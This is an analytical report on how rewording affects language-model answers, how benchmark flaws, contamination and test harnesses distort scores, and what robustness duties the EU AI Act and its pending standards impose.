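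Bias towards certain answers is better documented. MedGemma favours particular letters, and GPT-4.1 favours "yes". Rewording a problem can strengthen or weaken such a bias and so change the answer, even if the model understands the problem equally well.

Models also tend to give answers that are likely as text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, had to decode messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure was the same. Reasoning models did much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affected their accuracy. This could help explain why models give the stock reply to a familiar puzzle after someone has changed a fact in it.

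The same textbook describes a related weakness in how models store facts. A model may learn in training who a celebrity's parent is but be unable to name the celebrity when given the parent. If both facts are in the prompt, it can easily reverse them. Training evidently stored the fact in a form that let the model answer only one of the two questions.

### Inside three open models

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tried to find where in a model such failures begin. They took 677 problems from GSM8K and changed the names in 341 and the format of the numbers in 336, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". They tested three small open models from 2023 and 2024, and counted a flip whenever a model got the original problem right and the changed version wrong.

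| Model | Flips, all pairs | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Failures rescued by copying | Failures rescued by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

These flip rates are suspiciously high for such small edits. The published counts show that the rates are shares of all pairs, so for 63.1% of the pairs in the number group to flip, Mistral must have solved at least that share of the originals. Williamson and colleagues found that a Mistral model of the same size solved only 48.3% of GSM8K. The model versions may differ, the count may include answers that were wrong to begin with and then changed, or the program that read the answers may have made mistakes. Han and colleagues do not report how often a variant turned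 a wrong answer right, so the net drop is unknown.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, 28 or 32 in these models. Han and colleagues read off which token the model would predict if it stopped at each layer, and found the first layer where the predictions for the original and the variant differed. In all three models, this happened about two layers earlier, on average, for problems that flipped than for those that didn't. The kind of edit may explain part of this gap. About 70% of Mistral's flips involved number formats, compared with a third of its other pairs, and a new number format may change the model's processing sooner than a new name does.

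They then took 60 failures from each model and copied internal values from the successful run into the failed one at the places where the two differed. In Llama, this restored the right answer in 43 of the 60 cases. This is consistent with the later layers being able to finish the problem once the earlier ones have read it properly. However, the copied values may already have contained part of the solution.

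Another test suggests that the models were close to answering correctly when they failed. Switching off one component of the model, a layer at a time, corrected 46 of Llama's 60 failures and 29 of Qwen's, even though it gave the model no information about the original wording. There were about 30 layers to try, so each failure had many chances to be corrected by accident.

Han and colleagues also tried steering, which adds the average difference between the original and variant runs to the model's internal values. Steering fixed at most 12.2% of the failures, but a single correction should have fixed most of them if one common misreading had caused most of them. The researchers also divided failures into three types by how easily a failure can be located and repaired. They studied only one model of each type, so they cannot show that the types predict how hard a failure is to repair.

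### Two readings of a failure

A model that fails on a restated problem may lack the necessary competence, or it may have it but be unable to apply it to the new form. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) explains that most tests cannot distinguish these cases because their problems also require subject knowledge, several steps of reasoning or the ability to ignore distractions. A model can fail at any of these even when its basic procedure is sound.

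If the model lacks the competence, it should also do badly on new problems in the familiar form, especially ones longer than it has seen before. Training on one wording should help mainly with that wording. If the model has the competence but fails to apply it to restated problems, it should solve new problems in the familiar form, and restated ones once it has help converting them to that form.

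An experiment to separate the two would need newly generated problems, so that the model couldn't recall the answers. The model would solve some problems in the familiar form and others in the unfamiliar form. It would also convert some problems from the unfamiliar form to the familiar one, then solve its converted versions in a separate step.

| What the model lacks | Familiar form | Unfamiliar form | Converts first, then solves |
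|---|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| The ability to read the new form | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Only the link between the two | Good | Poor | Good |

The definitions of competence conflict in the middle row. Jiang and Zhai would say that the model falls short, while someone who cares only about the rule for ordering would say that the model has the rule and needs a better reader.

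The experiment also needs a control for the extra time and text that conversion allows. In the geometry study, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved greatly even on the Euclidean problems, which needed no conversion. The model should therefore also copy out some familiar problems before solving them. Only if converting helps more than copying would the gain be evidence that the model already had the competence.

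Existing results suggest that different models fail for different reasons. GPT-5.4's failures on lines of up to 1,024 names mostly came from not using an ability it had, since they almost disappeared with high reasoning effort. Qwen3.5-9B seems to have lacked a general rule, since what it learned from supervised fine-tuning did not carry over to front/behind problems.

### Picking the best rewrite afterwards

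Zhang and colleagues make the largest claim for hidden competence, concluding that some apparent gaps in ability come from how problems are presented. They tested eight models on 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and code. Their summary gives accuracy on the original statements as 43.7% to 63.6%, although their table lists Llama-3.1-8B at 42.5%. When they counted a problem as solved if the model got the original or any rewrite right, accuracy rose to between 80.0% and 86.4%, an average gain of 27.6 points.

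This is a best-of-*k* score, which nobody could achieve in practice because choosing the right version requires knowing the answer. Extra attempts alone can also raise it, especially when a question has few possible answers. For example, a model that guesses at random on six versions of a yes-or-no question will be right at least once 98% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues checked how much of the gain came from extra attempts by running controls on GPT-4o-mini:

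| What counted as solving a problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right on the original, one attempt | 43.7% |
| Right on the original in any of 3 attempts | 50.3% |
| Right on the original in any of 6 attempts | 54.8% |
| Right on the original or any of 5 free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| Right on the version split into subgoals | 63.0% |
| Right on the original or any of the stored structured rewrites | 76.0% |

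Repeated attempts and free paraphrases account for about half of the rise from 43.7% to 76.0%. The rest seems to come from the structured rewrites, which split a problem into subgoals, recast it as another kind of task, or strip away detail. The subgoal result is the most persuasive because each problem had only one such rewrite, so it couldn't come from picking the best of several.

But the controls used GPT-4o-mini, whose results were atypical. The subgoal version raised its accuracy by 19.3 points, compared with an average of about 2.4 for the other seven models. Its score on the original problems may also have been unusually low. On a second set of 1,064 problems from the same benchmarks, it solved 58.5%, almost 15 points more than on the originals, while no other model improved by more than about 7. The controls need to be repeated on a stronger model before anyone applies them to the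 whole 27.6 points. A gain from subgoals also doesn't prove that the model could have planned the solution itself.

The second set of problems was a fairer test, because Zhang and colleagues fixed a rule for choosing rewrites before seeing any results from that set. GPT-4o used the preferences learned from the first set to decide whether and how to rewrite each problem. It rewrote 18.7% of the problems, and accuracy on those rose by an average of 11.0 points. Across all the problems, the gain was only 2.0 points. Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 31.2 points also raised the 11.0 average considerably. The median gain was 7.5 points, and GPT-5-mini gained only 2.0.

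Accuracy on the rewritten problems fell by 5.6 points when GPT-4o chose rewrites without the learned preferences, and rose by 0.8 points when rewrites were chosen at random. The overall scores for these two comparisons are less reliable. When GPT-4o chose without the preferences, Llama-3.1-8B's overall accuracy fell from 41.6% to 34.9%, but its accuracy on the rewritten problems fell by only 1.0 point, so most of the overall drop must have come from problems whose text had not changed.

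The results are good evidence that stating a problem better can help, at least for weaker models, but much weaker evidence that the models could already solve more than 80% of the problems.

### Monsters and globes

People also find some versions of a problem much harder than others. In papers published between 1974 and 1977, including *The understanding process* (1976), John Hayes and Herbert Simon studied problem isomorphs, which are problems with the same structure but different cover stories. They based these problems on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

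In one version of the Tower of Hanoi, three monsters of different sizes pass globes to each other. A monster holding two globes may pass only the larger, and only to a monster that isn't holding an even larger one. The monsters act as the pegs and the globes as the disks. In another version, the monsters keep their globes but change the globes' sizes, so the monsters act as the disks and the sizes as the pegs. Every legal move in one version corresponds to a legal move in the other, and the shortest solutions have the same length.

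People took about twice as long on average to solve the size-changing problems as the globe-passing ones, according to the summary in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991). Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tried a wider range of versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with pegs and disks.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick favour an explanation based on memory. To check a move in the size-changing version, a person has to imagine a globe's new size and compare it with another monster's globe, so they have one more thing to keep in mind than in the globe-passing version. People began with a long phase of slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they had practised the rules enough to plan two moves ahead, they finished quickly, and this final phase took about the same time in every version.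 *Thinking With a Mouse* describes an experiment in which people who could move the pieces on a screen solved a size-changing problem in half the time of those using pencil and paper.

That pattern fits the second reading of a failure. The unfamiliar story strained people's memory, and they did much better when practice or a screen reduced the strain. Reasoning effort may help language models in a similar way, by giving them room to write down what they would otherwise have to work out all at once.

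The comparison has limits. The ratios measure time, while most tests of models measure accuracy. People also got immediate feedback, because they had to take back an illegal move and reread the rule. A new cover story is also a much bigger change than replacing "in front of" with "behind", and people are almost always consistent on smaller restatements, such as those in InvariantBench.

### Whether people should set the standard

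Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it is right on every version of every problem that a rule governs. A person who had to order 1,024 names from shuffled sentences would surely make a mistake somewhere, yet nobody would conclude that they don't understand the word "behind". A requirement that competent people would fail cannot be a fair definition of competence. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly warn against holding models to standards that people would not meet.

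The argument works against the view that a single slip proves a model lacks the competence. It is less effective against Jiang and Zhai's requirement as an ideal, since Chomsky's ideal speaker never slips either. We excuse people's mistakes because we can explain them by tiredness or limited memory, and because they mostly disappear when people get more time or a pencil. We should excuse a model's mistakes too if they disappear under similar conditions, which we can test by allowing more reasoning effort. If the model still fails on short, clear restatements when it has plenty of room to work, the comparison with people no longer excuses its mistakes, because people rarely fail on those.

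A stricter standard may still be reasonable for a tool that many people use, but the number of people affected does not by itself justify asking more of a model than of doctors. Suppose a health service uses one model to answer a million questions a day, and for 1% of them, or 10,000, whether the answer is right depends on the wording. Doctors who together answered the same questions with the same rate of mistakes would fail just as many people.

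The better reason is that the model's mistakes are alike. Different doctors misunderstand different phrases, and a doctor can ask the patient what they meant or pass the case to a colleague. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a phrase common in one region could mislead it repeatedly, and a second copy would probably not catch the mistake. A health service could reasonably refuse to use such a model even if it made fewer mistakes than the service's doctors. That decision would be about whether the model is safe to use, and would not settle whether it has the competence.

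## What a benchmark score can and cannot certify

A health service choosing a model will often have a published score, such as 95% on a medical examination, but will rarely run experiments to find out whether an ability is masked or missing. The score describes one model's answers to one set of questions under one set of conditions. Claiming that the model is competent in medicine goes much further, because that claim also covers questions nobody has written yet.

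### From a score to a claim of competence

The score supports the claim only if several other things are true:

- The items are sound, so each has a right answer and the scoring program accepts it.
- The model did not see the items or their answers in training.
- The items are a fair sample of the field.
- The form of the items doesn't matter, so the model would have done as well with other wording.
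- The test conditions resemble those in which people will use the model.

All five must hold, so good evidence for four cannot make up for the failure of the fifth. Moderate doubts also compound. A buyer who is 90% sure of each one would be only 59% sure of all five (0.9⁵) if the doubts were independent.

Psychologists have studied this kind of inference for decades under the name construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl on traits that nobody can observe directly, such as depression. A questionnaire about sleep and appetite might predict later episodes of depression fairly well but still measure it poorly, because it leaves out low mood. So psychologists check both whether the questions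 cover the subject and whether the scores predict anything outside the test. Tests of a model's clinical reasoning need the same checks, because that ability can't be observed directly either.

Benchmark makers often skip them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. (When two experts read the same paper they agreed only moderately, so these figures are approximate.)

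### Broken items in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and the project's code, and its repair is checked with hidden tests. Few benchmarks have been checked as carefully. OpenAI built it in 2024 from an older, messier benchmark by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

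OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems turned out to have serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned. For example, one set of tests would run only if the repair contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem had not asked for.

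The auditors picked problems that were difficult for a strong model, so the 59.4% applies only to those problems and not to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could legitimately pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, which left only about three percentage points below that limit for measuring further progress.

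A model that has seen the answers can pass a flawed test more easily than one that has not. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled release notes that named the parameter the tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each could reproduce parts of some official repairs or problem texts, and Gemini needed only a problem's identification number. This shows that all three had seen some of the material in training, but not how many points that added to their scores. Epoch AI, an independent research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

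OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers found 249 (34.1%).

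A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passes about 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some of those passes may be harmless, because a correct repair also passes a test that is too lenient. But the engineers named lenient tests, which let incomplete repairs through, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and the total score doesn't show which effect is larger.

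### A fair sample of the field

Even a perfect set of unseen items may represent the field badly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME is therefore a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% used only items from readily available data. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined set of tasks, and fewer than 10% used complete tasks from real work.

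An average score can also hide a model's weakness in one part of a field. If a tenth of the questions on a medical exam are about children, a model that makes all its mistakes on those questions can score 95% overall while getting half of them wrong.

It is hard to know what population a benchmark's items should be drawn from. For Jiang and Zhai's ordering problems, the program defines the whole family, so random sampling is easy, but medicine has no such definition. Alaa and colleagues suggest using hospital records to see which conditions a particular group of patients has, then checking how well a benchmark covers them. This would make the sample representative of that hospital's patients, but not necessarily of those at a hospital with older or poorer patients.

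### What synonyms did to scores and rankings

Bean and colleagues recommend asking the same question in several phrasings, which examiners of people have no reason to do. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of how such rephrasing affects published scores, in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They tested 23 models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks that Llama-3.3-70B had rewritten in two ways. One rewrite replaced words with synonyms, and the other changed the grammar, for example from active to passive, while keeping the words as far as possible.

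| Benchmark | Task | Average drop: synonyms | Average drop: grammar | Ranking agreement: synonyms | Ranking agreement: grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose one of four options | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | Find the answer in a Wikipedia passage | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | Answer open questions about clinical cases | 1.25 out of 50 | 0.54 out of 50 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

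The study's own example suggests that faulty rewrites caused part of the drop of almost 8 points on MMLU. The question is about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right option is "Hierarchy of needs". The rewrite turns this into "Ladder of necessities", and another option, "Expectancy-value", into "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories, so replacing them with synonyms removes the cue that the question was meant to test. Kostić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep technical terms but report no human check that it did. Synonyms lowered scores much less on SQuAD, where the rewriting model had to leave the answer unchanged. The paraphrases that Romanou and colleagues used also lowered most models' scores very little.

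The same doubt applies to the finding that larger models were less robust on MMLU. A model loses nothing on a spoiled question it couldn't have answered anyway, so models that know more have more points to lose. GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7 points and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.1. But as a share of the points each had scored above the 25% expected from guessing, the larger model lost 16% and the smaller one 21%.

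Kostić and colleagues also conclude that leaderboards are brittle, and here their figures are more reassuring than their wording. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs,

which is 1 when two rankings match exactly. With 23 models there are 253 pairs. A τ of 0.98 means that only two or three pairs of models swapped places, and a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 did. Many of those models had nearly equal scores to begin with. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD with synonyms, but by one of the study's measures the models in 8th to 12th place on the original questions were only 0.4 points apart.

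So the wording of problems seems to affect a model's score more than its rank against other models. This makes the score useful for comparing two models, but less useful for knowing whether a model that scores 80% would still solve 80% of the problems if they were worded differently.

### One model with two scores

The software that runs a test can affect the score even more than the wording does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how few moves the model needs compared with people. A program called a harness shows the model each game, carries out its moves and controls how much of its earlier thinking the model can still use.

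ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the organisation that runs the benchmark, gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower one comes from a standard harness that is the same for every company's models, and in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The higher one comes from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI's own products do. The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, so the full results give a fairer comparison:

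| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, scores differed by at least 36 points between the two harnesses. Effort affected scores a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all in the other. The puzzles were the same throughout, so someone who saw only the left-hand column could easily have mistaken a limit imposed by the test program for a limit of the model.

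OpenAI had made this complaint about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings used in ChatGPT and Codex. It has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is sound for customers who will use those products. A hospital that builds its own software around the model may be closer to the standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which seems right because the score depends on both the model and the harness.

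Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

### What an examination shows about a person and a model

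A professional examination supports conclusions about people partly because those who sit it have other abilities and experience that it doesn't need to test. A doctor who answers a hard question about kidney failure has almost certainly met patients, can hold a conversation, and would notice if a patient turned grey. A model can answer the same question without having any of the other abilities a doctor would have. Alaa and colleagues add that examiners have refined such tests over decades by watching how people perform, and that there is no compelling reason to assume the tests serve the same purpose for models.

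Even for people, an exam score often supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. Spain's medical examination ranks candidates for specialist training. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* explains that the examination makes up 90% of a candidate's final grade and the academic record the other 10%, and that those who win a place then train for four to five years in an accredited hospital or clinic. A high mark can help a candidate win a place to train as a cardiologist, but nobody takes it as proof that the candidate can already work as one.

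*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the 839 valid questions in the January 2026 examinations for medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The models, all from late 2025, were GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models. Using two prompts for each made 12 configurations, and each configuration answered every question once. The best, GPT-5.2 at high effort, got 94.8% right. The average candidate scored 65.3% in medicine, 55.9% in nursing and 61.3% in pharmacy.

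The researchers then tested whether questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. For each question, they compared the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of the 12 configurations that did. The rank correlation between these shares was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for both groups and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

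Some of the mismatch is unavoidable. All 12 configurations answered the same 80.7% of the questions correctly, so those questions tie for easiest. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated models that scored as high as the real ones and found the same questions hard as people do, but were uniformly better at answering them. The simulated correlation was about 0.63, clearly above the observed 0.40. The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that most candidates got wrong and every configuration got right, but there were 147.

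If a candidate solves the hardest questions, an examiner can reasonably assume that they would manage easier ones on the same topic. The assumption is weaker for a model whose order of difficulty differs from the human one. That difference doesn't imply that the model is less competent, just as it isn't a flaw in a pocket calculator that it does long division as easily as 2 + 2.

The models' errors gave no further sign that they think differently from people. When a configuration was wrong, it picked the candidates' most popular wrong answer 63.7% of the time, about as often as that answer's popularity would predict. The study also found no clear evidence that the models used a simple shortcut. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, but the configurations did no better on questions where surface clues like this pointed to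 the correct answer, after adjusting for how easy those questions were for people.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues follow the educational researcher Michael Kane in setting out their evidence as a series of inferences: from answers to a score, from the score to other questions of the same kind, from there to real work, and finally to a decision. They consider the first inference supported, the second uncertain, and clinical competence untested. They used one year's examinations and ran each configuration once. They didn't check whether the models had seen related questions, and they didn't reword any questions. They stress that their results do not make the examinations any less valid for people.

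### How well scores predict performance in use

Benchmark scores still have advantages. A computer can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers in seconds, every model can answer the same questions, and outsiders can repeat the test. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety checked its set-up by reproducing the figures that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Outsiders can't check a company's assurance that its model feels smarter in this way. Even Alaa and colleagues, who severely criticise medical benchmarks, credit the ImageNet benchmark with much of the progress in computer vision over the past decade.

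Scores also often rise because models have improved. Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness is too large for any fault described here to explain easily, and OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress when it was new. Both suggest that benchmarks are most informative in the middle of their range. Near the top, a growing share of the remaining failures comes from broken items, and models become hard to tell apart. In the Spanish study, the six GPT-5.2 configurations scored between 93.8% and 94.8%. With 839 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so their order means very little.

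In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) is much more pessimistic. He argues that developers now design models to do well on benchmarks, which makes the scores poor measures of general ability, just as coaching for an IQ test raises the result and makes it less predictive. He cites interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks to choose or develop models, most of whom doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks. He also suspected that models could do well on research-level mathematics problems through complex but superficial shortcuts. His complaint about missing evidence has held up better than this suspicion, which looks weak if OpenAI is right that GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, since nobody can have trained a model on answers that did not exist.

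There is little direct evidence on how well a benchmark score predicts performance in use. Only 31.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any comparison to a more realistic setting. In medicine, Alaa and colleagues propose matching examination questions with the records of real patients who had similar conditions, then checking whether the models that do better on the questions also diagnose more of the patients correctly. In their first experiments with clinical data, they found significant gaps in the validity of popular medical benchmarks. They present these experiments only as a proof of concept, and a stronger result would need many models and several hospitals.

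Benchmark scores can correlate well with real-world performance without showing how high that performance is. For example, three models might score 70%, 80% and 90% on an examination but diagnose 40%, 50% and 60% of real patients correctly. The examination ranks them perfectly but overstates each model's accuracy on patients by 30 percentage points. A buyer who only wants the best of the three can rely on the scores, but a regulator who requires 90% accuracy on patients would be badly misled.

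### Refutation and proof

Even if every link in the chain held, the score would not prove competence in Jiang and Zhai's strict sense. No finite number of successes can establish that kind of competence, though one reliable failure can refute it.

To see why, suppose a program adds two numbers correctly unless one of them is above 1,000, in which case it returns zero. On a test that uses only smaller numbers, it gets the same perfect score as a program that always adds correctly. Lengthening the test doesn't help unless the new questions include numbers above 1,000, and for any finite test there is some faulty program that passes it. GPT-5.4 at high effort came close to being a real example. Its results were near-perfect on restated lines of up to 1,024 names and much worse at 2,048, although the rewrites there were also harder. ARC Prize likewise said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect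 score would not prove general intelligence, and it repeated this when Astra came close to one.

Refutation is logically simple but takes some care in practice, because a failure, like a success, can have causes other than the model's ability. If a model fails a task because the tests require a function name that the task never mentioned, the failure doesn't show a lack of skill. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% would have been poor evidence that it couldn't learn a new game. Before treating a failure as a refutation, a tester has to confirm that the item is sound, that the model fails it repeatedly and that the harness is not the cause.

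Most buyers don't need the strict claim. They want to know whether a model will be right on, say, at least 95% of the questions their staff will ask. A single failure can't refute that weaker claim, and a finite test can support it to a stated degree of confidence if the test items are a random sample of those questions. That confidence doesn't extend to questions that the sampling could never have picked. If every item came from an exam paper, the test can't establish how well the model handles the same problems in a patient's own words.

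## What robustness rules require in law, standards and regulated sectors

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, will soon require some AI systems to be robust before anyone may put them on the EU market. The Act does not define robustness or give a way to measure it. Technical standards are supposed to do both, but the European standard on robustness is still at an early stage.

### The text of Article 15

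The duty is in Article 15, which applies to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the official text, which has five paragraphs:

1. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must design it to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must perform consistently in those respects throughout its life.
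2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy and robustness.
3. The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics behind it.
4. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that come from its interaction with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans can help to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
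5. The system must resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses, for example by tampering with its training data or using adversarial examples.

No paragraph of Article 15 contains a numerical threshold. Suppose a company sells a program that uses a language model to sort job applications. The program judges 90% of applications correctly as the applicants wrote them, but only 80% after a harmless rewording. The company has to decide for itself whether that result is appropriate and whether it could have made the program more resilient.

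The fourth paragraph comes closest to covering ordinary restatement, since applicants describe the same experience in different ways. But "inconsistencies" could equally mean contradictory records, and the article gives no example to settle which is meant. The fifth paragraph mentions inputs that make a model fail, but only in deliberate attacks, not ordinary rewording.

Article 15 requires providers to declare results only for accuracy. Article 13, which covers information for organisations that use a system, also requires the instructions to include the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system, but the provider chooses the test.

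### Which systems, and from what date

Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, mentions biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already has to meet EU safety law, such as a medical device.

Article 15 applies to complete systems, so a general language model is not high-risk merely because someone could use it to screen job applicants, although a recruitment program built on that model normally would be. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act and can follow a voluntary code of practice to help meet them.

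The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment postpones only some of the Act's duties, so the National Law Review warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause. Late standards were one reason for the delay. According to the introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, the lack of standards and of national arrangements for checking systems had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

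### How a provider shows that it complies

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. These include risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight and compliance with Article 15 (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Vagueness*). The provider can then put the CE mark on the system, but must also keep technical documentation and monitor the system after the sale.

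For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so it would choose the robustness test, run it and judge the result. If a medical device already needs approval from an independent body, that body must also consider the AI requirements.

A harmonised standard would narrow the provider's choices. This is a European standard that the European Commission requests from the official standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Companies don't have to follow it, but once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which would have to show that the system does not comply.

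The choice of tests in the standard therefore matters. If the standard required tests with typing errors but none with reworded text, a recruitment program that passed would be presumed to comply even if its decisions depended heavily on wording. An authority that noticed the problem would have to prove that the program did not comply.

### A robustness standard without a draft

The Commission requested standards on ten subjects, with accuracy and robustness as separate items. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request in May 2023 and missed the April 2025 deadline. In October 2025, they asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. To save time, a draft can skip the final vote if its public consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next edition.

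Guides to the Act often refer readers to prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness" ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). That reference is out of date. The document belongs to a series called the AI trustworthiness framework, which, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, is meant to cover five of the ten subjects. The standards bodies have since divided the series differently:

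| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Transparency, previously accuracy and robustness | Draft listed |
| 3 | Human oversight | German consultation until 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Short description published |
| 5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

The change is easy to miss because the public records are inconsistent. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), from Serbia's standards body, describes Part 2 as covering accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists the same part as "Transparency". The German record, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), keeps the old title but describes the new subject. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, recommends prEN 18229-2 in a non-binding guide to robustness meant for use until the standards are ready, so providers who follow the guide may get a document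 about transparency instead.

The DIN page for the new robustness project gives little more than a title and a start date. According to StandICT.eu, Part 4 will provide terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy for AI systems in any sector. Neither page mentions language models, reworded text or a particular test. The old joint draft was also supposed to include a method for adapting general requirements to particular fields, but it isn't clear whether Part 5 will keep it.

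The robustness project began in August 2026 and is unlikely to produce a finished standard by the end of the year, even if the drafters reuse much of the earlier text. DIN opened a consultation on Part 3 that same week, and it lasts two months. After a standard is published, the Commission has to review it before the Official Journal can cite it. Companies with recruitment or credit systems may therefore have to design and test them before they know what the standard requires.

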